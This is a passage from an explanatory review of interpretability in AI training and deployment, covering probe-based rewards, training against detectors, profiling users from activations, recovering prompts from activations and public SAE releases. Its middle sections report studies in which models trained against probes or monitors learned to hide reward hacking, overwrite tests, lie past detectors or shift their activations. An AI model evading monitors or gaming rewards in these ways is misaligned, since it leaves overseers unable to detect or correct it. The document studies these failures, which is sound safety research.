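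This weakens the explanation for SAERL's measured gains but not the gains themselves, because a curriculum can work without its features representing reasoning. The features that shape the curriculum come from a different model than the one being trained, and even an SAE for a Llama model raised accuracy from 49.5% to 50.4%. The features may therefore describe the problems more than they describe the model being trained. The most common topic in a cluster covers only about 11% of its problems on average, so the clusters aren't just school subjects. But they do differ in solution length and format, and length is among the inputs. When Jing and colleagues trained a separate model to predict difficulty, 97 of its 100 most useful inputs were SAE features. SAE features make up about the same share of all 986 inputs, so this doesn't show that they predict difficulty better than the simple statistics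 that make up the rest. SAE features can also encode length and format, so their advantage over raw activations doesn't show that they track reasoning.

The doubts matter less for the other uses. Stray Chinese, endless repetition and bold text are surface properties, so developers only need a feature that tracks surface cues. A good test of SAERL would be to build the same curriculum from length, formatting and word counts alone. If that worked as well, the counterfactual impact of interpretability here would be close to zero, because developers could get the same gain without it.

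## Using internal signals as training rewards

Bhalla and colleagues used internal features to correct a reward, but a model's internals can also supply most of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model to hallucinate less, that is, to make fewer false factual claims. Goodfire announced the work as its first concrete demonstration of guiding training with interpretability. Critics object that training on a detector may teach a model to hide what the detector is built to find, so developers would lose a safety tool in exchange for a more capable model.

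### How probe scores become rewards

A program can check answers in mathematics, but checking a biography takes much longer because a person or a language model with web search has to look up every claim. Long answers from Gemma 3 12B, the model in this experiment, contain more than 60 claims on average. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran these checks on only a sample and trained probes to predict the results.

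Gemma answered questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the factual claims and used web search to mark each one as supported or not. The team used these labels to train one probe to find the words that make up a claim and another to estimate the probability that the claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

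Training then repeats four steps:

1. The probes flag claims in the model's answer that are probably false.
2. In a separate conversation, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads that response, and a reward probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that it properly deals with the error. Retractions and corrections have separate reward probes.
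4. Reinforcement learning updates the model with these rewards.

The full reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma grades legibility and relevance by reading the text. These two grades are multiplied by the probe's score, so gibberish gets no reward even if the probe gives it 0.9. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact, so the team also pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

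The probes remain in use after training. They flag claims as the model writes, and the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe picks the best draft of that kind. The chosen draft goes into the answer, and the model continues from there. At this stage the reward probes can read the trained model's own activations, so a second model isn't needed. In a test on one training run, this change made almost no difference to how often the repairs succeeded.

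### What the training achieved

The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from putting the repairs into the answer, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. Without the probes, the trained model would therefore reduce hallucinations by about 10%. The original Gemma, with the probes and repairs but no reinforcement learning, already reduced them by roughly 31%, so the training contributed at most about half of the total.

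The system caught 56% of the hallucinations. It corrected 22% of those it caught, properly retracted another 36% and mishandled the rest.

The cost advantage is clearer. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The team estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. A cheaper alternative is to have Gemma grade its own repairs from 1 to 10, but using the probes to choose among 256 drafts gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using those grades. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about repair quality that its written grades leave out, which is the best reason to credit interpretability for the result.

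A model can hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims, so Goodfire checked for this. Without repairs in the text, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than one point, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes this as no degradation, which slightly overstates the result. In rare cases, repeated repairs also made an answer degenerate.

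The evaluation used the same Gemini set-up as the training labels, so part of the improvement may be agreement with Gemini's mistakes, although the team audited the labels by hand. The system rewards both supplying the right fact and admitting uncertainty. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction, learning the first is mostly a capability gain, while learning the second is closer to safety.

### Intentional design

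Goodfire calls its wider programme intentional design. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. He compares this to selective breeding and wants something more like genetic engineering. Interpretability tools would show what a model is about to learn from each example, and developers would choose which parts it learns.

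McGrath's example is a text that solves a mathematics problem in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. An SAE can split the lesson into labelled parts:

contribution of a feature = average over tokens of z(γ·d)

Here z is the feature's strength, and γ·d is the gradient's component along the feature's direction, which SAERL also uses to select problems. A developer could then ask in plain English for less pirate talk, and the training system would leave out the parts labeled as pirate talk. McGrath also imagines a language model with a written constitution making these choices for every example, which the essay calls "giving gradient descent a choice".

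The programme aims to make the training process itself aligned and to let models learn more from less feedback. The second would be a considerable capability gain. McGrath says that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence.

McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate directions from each update fails, because training on the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. The programme's main principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. McGrath says that better algorithms exist and names several related methods, but doesn't spell out an algorithm.

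A later Goodfire paper comes closer to a real test. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied OLMo 3 7B, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training. It gives up correct answers more readily when a user objects. Fewer than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic, and filtering the data hardly helped. The team instead added a penalty:

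penalty = [(∇s·v)(h·v)]²

Here, s measures how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one, ∇s shows how s changes with the activations h, and v is the direction for sycophancy. The penalty is zero if a small move along v leaves the preference unchanged. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the model kept the benchmark gains from preference training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. This is the kind of selective learning McGrath describes, although it requires having a direction for the unwanted trait in advance.

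### Why training on a detector may ruin it

In 2025, Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique." If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops firing, the model may have become honest, or its deception may have taken a form that the probe misses. The probe's readings look equally good in both cases, so the developer may not notice that the probe no longer works.

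The best-known example involves a model's written reasoning rather than its activations. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second language model to read a reasoning model's visible reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat on a task. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites the OpenAI work as evidence that such penalties can obscure the reasoning about cheating without stopping the cheating.

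With probes, the product rule from calculus separates two kinds of change. If the model writes text y with probability π(y), and the probe gives that text a penalty s(y), then the gradient of the average penalty is

∇Σπ(y)s(y) = Σs(y)∇π(y) + Σπ(y)∇s(y)

The ∇π(y) term changes what the model writes, while the ∇s(y) term changes how the model represents the same text, so the ∇s(y) term can lower the probe's reading without improving the answers.

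A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful answers have activations (2, 0), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If training moves the harmful answers to (0, 2), the old probe reads 0 for everything, but a new probe on the second number separates the two groups perfectly. In a worse case, harmful answers might be at (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and harmless ones at (2, −2) or (−2, 2). No linear probe can then separate the two groups, although the product of the two numbers still does.

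Fel and colleagues found something like the worse case in an image model. They used a standard method to erase linear traces of a picture's background from one layer. A newly fitted linear probe on that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, the model had turned the information back into a form that linear probes could read.

### When evasion appeared

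Models learn to evade a probe most easily when the training gradient passes through it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) trained two models that comply with harmful requests, one of them an abliterated Llama 3 8B. When the probe stayed fixed, its penalty fell to zero but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmfulness substantially. The same method raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

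The training also made models much harder to abliterate. Removing the refusal directions raised the ordinary Llama 3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the trained models' scores by only −0.03 to +0.07. This is probably because the trained models hardly ever refused explicitly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were disrupted text.

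Libon and colleagues conclude that monitoring still works, because newly fitted probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and also tested the original probe. The table shows their Mistral 7B results for the least harmful version of each model that kept 95% of its general ability and still answered at least 80% of safe requests.

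| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the live model's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Updating the probe therefore helped change behaviour but didn't keep the original probe working. Using the score only as a reward did keep it working, but the model refused more safe requests. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 0.64 fits a separate experiment that the team ran three times. In that experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve number puzzles without opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%, while every method that used the internal score reduced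 it to nearly zero. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, but only to 87–90% when they didn't.

Wong and colleagues got a less reassuring result using rewards alone. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. A probe read the model's activations during training and lowered the reward when it detected cheating, but no gradient passed through the probe. In most runs, the model learned to cheat anyway. At first it found cheating code that the probe already misjudged. Later, its activations for the same text also shifted, lowering the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

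Two differences may explain why Fel and colleagues saw so little evasion. They trained their puzzle probe on examples of the same task, whereas Wong's team trained theirs on other data. The puzzles also allowed an honest strategy to earn the full reward, while Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20% of the programming problems, which made cheating much more rewarding. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems led to less cheating. Training the probe on examples from the same task stopped the cheating, but in new runs the activations still drifted by 0.32, damage that a developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed.

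A larger penalty suppressed cheating more but also tended to increase the drift. The team avoided drift by dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, though some models still learned to write cheating code that the probe missed.

The effect of training on probe scores also depends on the training algorithm. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that preference training with probe scores kept toxicity much more detectable than the same training with an ordinary classifier. Probe scores had no such advantage in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

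### Frozen copies

Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard is the frozen copy. Its weights never change, so s(y) stays the same for any given text and the term with ∇s(y) is zero. Training can only reward the model for writing different text. The model's internal representations may still change as a side effect, but training no longer reinforces changes to them that fool the probe.

The safeguard can't prevent evasion through wording. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B in a setting that deliberately favoured undetected lies. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model's own representations couldn't affect it. If the detector catches a share t of lies, lying indiscriminately earns on average

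2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the reward for the truth once t exceeds one third. A model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies nevertheless lied 93% of the time, which suggests that it had learned which lies get through. With a detector that caught 95%, the model lied only 8% of the time.

Keeping the model close to an honest original also reduced lying. When this constraint was too weak, every answer began with the same cautious phrase about what "initial reports suggest". Training on a fixed set of answers, so that the model could not try out new lies, kept the lying rate below 25% for realistic detectors.

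Prasad and colleagues have some evidence that their model didn't fool the probes with its wording, because Gemini also judged the repairs and found improvement. They accept that it might do so with more training. In Fel and colleagues' longest runs with a frozen copy, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the harmfulness probe scored as safe.

### Held-out monitors and selective learning

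A developer can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, and McGrath proposes a version for interpretability tools. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, would guide training, while slower and more powerful ones, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals, would examine the finished model. McGrath acknowledges that interpretability tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things, which would make the test less independent.

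When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three others not used in training fell by 30–34%. These monitors read text, so probes might behave differently, but keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the one used in training.

Fitting a new linear probe after training is the most consistently successful remedy for language models. It worked for Libon and colleagues, for Wehner and Fritz, and in both of Fel and colleagues' reward experiments. It is also easy, because a developer can run old labelled texts through the trained model and use the resulting activations. However, success on old texts shows only that the model still represents the concept when it reads them. A model that has learned a new kind of deception might represent it differently.

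McGrath's alternative, choosing which parts of each update to apply, avoids penalising a detector directly. In an online forum discussion of the essay, one critic replied that this would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, training pressure would go into the parts they don't understand. This worry is reasonable because an SAE always leaves some of the activations unexplained. Fel and colleagues saw a simple case in the image model when they penalised one fixed direction for the background and the model began to represent the background along another. Recalculating the direction often enough kept the penalty effective, which suggests that selective learning can work if the tools are updated as the model changes.

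The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more general defence in 2026. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it happening. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe-based reward would. Yet compassion doesn't usually fade with age, as it might if the brain learned to evade the signal. Byrnes concludes that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful for safety, while others would make the problem worse. The argument supports research into the idea more than Goodfire's methods. Byrnes took no position on Goodfire and expected a theory of which connections are safe to look quite different from the company's work.

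### Whether these methods will reach frontier training

In the forum discussion, one critic saw Goodfire as a company whose selling point was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder overall. McGrath answered that they would endorse the approach for a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training tools from testing tools, and repeated that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

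The critic asked whether that ruled out selling to the leading AI companies, which openly pursue self-improving AI. McGrath thought such sales highly unlikely for commercial reasons. There are very few of these companies, they would want exclusive deals, and they could easily develop the technology themselves. But McGrath wouldn't promise never to sell to them, because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools, or techniques that help alignment and bring a small, limited gain in capability. McGrath thought even an excellent alignment technique would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that matter.

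The critic wasn't fully persuaded, because a leading company could buy Goodfire. McGrath also argued that useful techniques would probably require major changes to a customer's training system, which would be hard to make without revealing trade secrets. The critic doubted this, since a developer could add rewards from probes after the main training. *Features as Rewards* supports the critic on this point. Its reinforcement learning is standard apart from the source of the reward, and the published paper describes the method in enough detail for a leading company to try it without becoming a customer.

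## Reading user attributes and private text from activations

A developer who can probe a model's activations for false claims can also probe them for a user's age or income. Activations carry this information because a language model learns by predicting text, and the next words depend partly on who is writing. A message that mentions homework and a strict teacher probably comes from a child, and a model predicts the following words better if its activations reflect that. After chat training, the same information can influence the model's answers.

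### The dashboard study

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chat window that shows users what Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model, seems to infer about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find real chats labelled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users who had them. They dropped a non-binary category because the generated chats confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

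The team added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and probed the activations at the end of that sentence. These probes were right 94–98% of the time on held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. Probes that read the end of the user's own message were slightly less accurate, at 91–96%, but gave better steering vectors. When the team used these vectors to steer answers to 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user 93–100% of the time.

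Some effects were hard to spot without a comparison. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about transport to Hawaii. When the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard, which let them correct the estimates or "pin" them to a value of their choice. Many used it to see how the chatbot would treat someone else. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three found the answers more detailed when they pinned their gender to male. Seven worried about privacy, some of them about targeted advertising, and five found the display uncomfortable. But participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, and one said it was better to be able to see and adjust them if the model was going to make them anyway.

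After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. This accuracy surprised several participants. However, always guessing "a woman aged 18 to 64 with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants were adults with a degree, 11 were women, and only two were over 35.

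### Real conversations are harder to read

The probes' high accuracy on synthetic chats is explained by the chats themselves, which were written to reveal the imaginary users' attributes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words and letter sequences. It reached 92–98% accuracy, about as good as the probes, and did just as well when given only the user's side of the conversation. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the model had inferred anything about the users. The steering results are better evidence that something in the activations affects how the model treats people, and Garg's comparison doesn't weaken that evidence.

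In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using real conversations whose users had reported their own demographics. The probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. On the larger dataset, with 26,521 conversations, Gemma's F1 scores mostly stayed below 0.3 when every group counted equally. The team also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven attributes from the text. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. A single ordinary conversation evidently reveals much less than a synthetic one. A year of conversations might reveal a lot more, but this can't be tested with either dataset.

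A probe can also read the model's estimate accurately when the estimate itself is wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, aimed at the estimate directly. They first gave a model a conversation and multiple-choice questions about its user, and recorded the probability of each answer. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, political orientation, emotional state and whether the user had good intentions. A frozen copy of the model then got the questions without the conversation. The only thing it received from the conversation was a vector of 128 numbers:

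v = Ah

h′ = h₀ + Bv

Here h is the original model's activations after the conversation, and h₀ is the copy's activations while it processes the question. Training adjusted the matrices A and B until the copy's answers were similar to the original model's. The copy was not given the conversation, so all its information about the user came through v.

The team trained this on about 50,000 real chats and adversarial prompts, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes on v recovered the models' own answers with average F1 scores of 0.66–0.68. Probes trained on artificial introductions that stated or strongly hinted at the user's attribute scored 0.98–0.99 on similar introductions but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Much of the earlier research used such introductions, so its accuracy figures probably don't carry over to real users.

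Researchers can also edit the vector to change the estimate. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of answers about an attribute to the chosen value, compared with 21% for ordinary steering, but it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Changing the estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. This adds little to the danger from open-weight models, because people can already remove those models' refusals more completely.

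Holmov and colleagues also decoded the average of all the user vectors. In all three models, it corresponded to a male, European, middle-income and apolitical user with good intentions, but only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. A default like this could make a model less accurate about women. In the dashboard study, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, but that study used a different model and a very small sample.

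### Uncommon traits

Even an accurate probe makes many mistakes when few people have the trait it looks for. Suppose that 5% of a service's users have some medical condition, and that a probe has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It then flags 90% of the people who have the condition and correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. Among 10,000 users:

- 500 have the condition, and the probe flags 450 of them.
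- 9,500 don't have it, and the probe flags 950 of them anyway.

The probe flags 1,400 people and is right about 450, or 32%. In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of users with the trait. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 95 and make 83% of the flags right, so for uncommon traits specificity matters more than sensitivity.

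Only 32% of the people the probe flags have the condition, which would make it a terrible basis for denying someone insurance. It would still be useful to an advertiser, because those people are more than six times as likely to have the condition as the average user. Companies would therefore still have a commercial reason to profile people this way.

### Descriptions in plain language

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations it receives as input. They used it to uncover system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, among other things. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained similar decoders to describe what a model assumes about its user. They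 worried, for example, that a model could assume a user is paranoid and reinforce unfounded fears. Their decoder identified the model's assumptions better than asking the model directly did.

This takes little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a general-purpose model for reading activations, trained on about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Once it is trained, people can ask about a new trait without collecting labelled examples of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a method that generates written explanations without labelled examples.

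However, the answers are not very dependable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle answers in a plain sentence with no sign of how certain the answer is. It also cites tests of one set of oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Someone who asked such a system whether a user was pregnant might get a fluent answer based on almost no evidence.

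It is also unclear where a correct answer comes from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* whether these descriptions reveal anything about the model beyond what was in its input. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can perform as well as an ideal one by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. This makes it harder for researchers to tell what the model inferred, and it is also a privacy problem because activations can reveal the text.

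### From activations back to text

A chat model processes text from left to right, so its activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who has the activations and a copy of the model can therefore work out the text one token at a time, by checking which candidate token produces matching activations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token texts, but this procedure needs at most 256,000 attempts. The maximum number of attempts grows in proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially.

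The procedure would fail if many different texts produced the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers this almost never happens. For two different prompts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the activations at the last token:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. D is an analytic (very smooth) function of those weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have no chance of landing in. For any two prompts, the team could construct weights that make D positive, so D isn't zero everywhere. They also showed that ordinary training steps don't push the weights into the set where D is zero. The team then compared 100,000 prompts with one another in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found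 no two with the same activations.

Computers round numbers, so activations computed on two machines may differ slightly. This difference matters only if it is large compared with the gaps between candidates. If the two closest candidates are 0.6 apart, a difference below 0.3 can't make the wrong one look closer.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that text can be recovered from activations in practice. They used a language model to suggest likely next tokens, so they needed only about 100 attempts per token.

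| Team | Model | Prompts | Recovered exactly | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 1,000, up to 50 tokens each | 100% | About 2 minutes |
| Thomas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000, up to 50 tokens each | 99.7–100%, depending on the layer | About 2 minutes |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100, 20 tokens each | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 50, 10 tokens each | 100% | 112 seconds |
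| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 50, 10 tokens each | 100% | 549 seconds |

These prompts are short, although Thomas's team got similar results in small trials with more than 200 tokens. All the experiments in the table also assume an attacker with a lot of access, namely to the model's weights and the activations at every token in some layer. In principle, the last token's vector is enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work. For now, a company that keeps one vector per conversation therefore exposes much less than one that keeps the vector for every token.

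Thomas's team studied private inference, where a user runs a model on other people's computers without letting those people see the prompt. Encrypting the whole calculation is thousands of times slower than running it normally, so several proposed schemes instead let them see shuffled activations, on the theory that there are too many possible orders to try. The attack broke three of these schemes. In the conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), the team reports that the attack also works against defences that add noise, and proposes a scheme that splits the prompt's positions among several parties.

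Shuffling has also failed to protect a model's key-value (KV) cache. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) recovered which tokens a prompt contained, but not their order, for all 3,000 prompts and 13 model configurations tested. The attacker first had to send a long test prompt to learn how the system scrambled its cache, and the attack relied on the system reusing its secret settings for other people's prompts.

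### Protective uses

Companies can also use activations to find private information and remove it. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector that the two companies built. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main model and processes each message. An SAE turns the small model's activations into features, and a classifier uses these to label each token. The team trained the classifier only on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' real data.

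Rakuten's detector had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same small model to find the personal data. It cost between 10 and 500 times less than larger models that did the job about as well by reading the text. SAE features also generalized better than raw activations from synthetic to real messages. But a smaller text model that the team had fine-tuned for the task found just as much of the personal data when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when a partial match was enough, so Rakuten could probably have built a good detector without interpretability.

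Goodfire gives a sensible reason for choosing probes: once a company is running one, it can add many more with almost no added overhead. But this is equally true of probes for religion or income, so a system installed to protect personal data already has most of what is needed to profile people.

The dashboard also helps protect users by showing them what the model assumes about them, so they can object. They can look for discrimination by changing one assumption and asking the same question again. A different answer is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model treats real users this way, because steering may change the activations more than a normal conversation would and can affect more than the chosen attribute.

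Measuring how models treat real users requires comparing the answers those users get. Neplenbroek and colleagues added 50 questions on each of five subjects, including salaries and medical advice, to real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographics did. Because topic is partly a proxy for demographics, this doesn't rule out unfair treatment, but the weak probe results make it less likely that the models first infer someone's group and then act on it. The probes helped test that explanation, but the differences were already visible in the models' ordinary outputs.

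### Who could read these signals

The company that runs a model can read its activations most easily, but it usually has the text as well, so recovering text from activations gives it nothing new. Probing for user attributes is more useful to the company. A probe takes little compute, and it can detect an estimate of a user's attributes that affects the model's answers but never appears in them. This is valuable for an audit, and also for a company that wants to tailor its answers without users noticing.

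Text recovery is a risk mainly when someone holds a model's activations but isn't supposed to see the text. One example is a service that splits a model's layers among several participants' machines. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) develops attacks by participants who see only the intermediate results. A leaked cache, or a log of activations that a company kept for research, would create a similar risk. Whoever holds the activations would normally also need the model's weights, which are easy to get for an open-weight model and hard to get for a closed one.

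Ordinary customers of a closed model have the least access to its internals, but *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the model's next-token probabilities reveal its final activations, apart from an unknown linear transformation. An API that returns enough of these probabilities therefore leaks some internal information. Customers already know what they typed, so the secret most at risk is any hidden system prompt.

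Better engineering can close some of these gaps. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes running the steps that handle a client's data inside a protected virtual machine, so that the cloud company can't see the prompt or the response. The output is exactly the same as the original model's. However, the design wouldn't stop a service from profiling its own users if the service controls what runs inside the virtual machine.

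### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Regulators have said more about how it applies to a model's weights than to its activations. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original data into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this reasoning concerns training data and doesn't address the activations a model computes from a user's prompt. They argue that anyone who stores or transmits these activations should have the same legal obligations as someone handling the prompt itself.

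This argument is convincing for a complete set of activations from a model whose weights are available, since recovering the text takes minutes. It is less clear for a single vector, or for activations held by someone without access to the model. The output of a probe is probably an easier case. If a company records that a named customer is likely to be poor, that is information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true and regardless of whether it came from activations.

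The GDPR generally requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing beforehand, and *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* notes that authorities have already enforced this against language model providers. A sensible assessment would include any activations a company keeps, because a conversation may still be recoverable from cached activations after the company deletes the text at a user's request.

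## Public releases of sparse autoencoders and steering tools

Many of the uses described so far start from a dictionary of features. Outsiders often don't have to train one, because companies and research groups release dictionaries and related tools for free. Nearly all of these releases are for open-weight models, since a dictionary is of little use unless the user can read or change the model's activations. These releases save users a lot of expensive work, but someone with bad intentions may not have needed to do that work.

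### What a release contains

Among public releases, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) save users the most computing power. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. The project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

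A single dictionary is much cheaper. For one with 131,000 features, a batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, and the team trained most dictionaries of this size on 8 billion tokens:

8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds

That is about a day, not counting the time to compute the activations. Storing the activations takes roughly 100 tebibytes of disk space for one position in one layer of the 9B model.

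Rougher dictionaries take less compute to train. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours, including collecting the activations. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, but trains each dictionary on only 110 million tokens of code. Ghosh and Mathai's comparison suggests that many features in such dictionaries would change with more training. A full release therefore helps most with work that needs good dictionaries for every layer, such as tracing a computation from beginning to end, and less with changing one behaviour, which often takes only one layer.

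Labels that describe what features respond to save users the work of interpreting the features themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and steering features, first collected labels through a game in which players wrote over 10,000 explanations of individual neurons. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. Language models now write most labels, and Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, released data that includes more than 50 million explanations. Labelling with a leading model is expensive at this scale, and checking the labels costs even more. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that a cheaper model, trained to translate activations into English, wrote passable labels for some features. They don't know why this works, and the model sometimes makes up explanations.

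Many releases also include the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so that users can check the feature's label themselves. This matters most for models that few people can run. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* came with databases of such texts for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It also reports that steering R1 fails from the start of its reasoning and works only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Steering some features too strongly makes R1 return to its original behaviour before it becomes incoherent.

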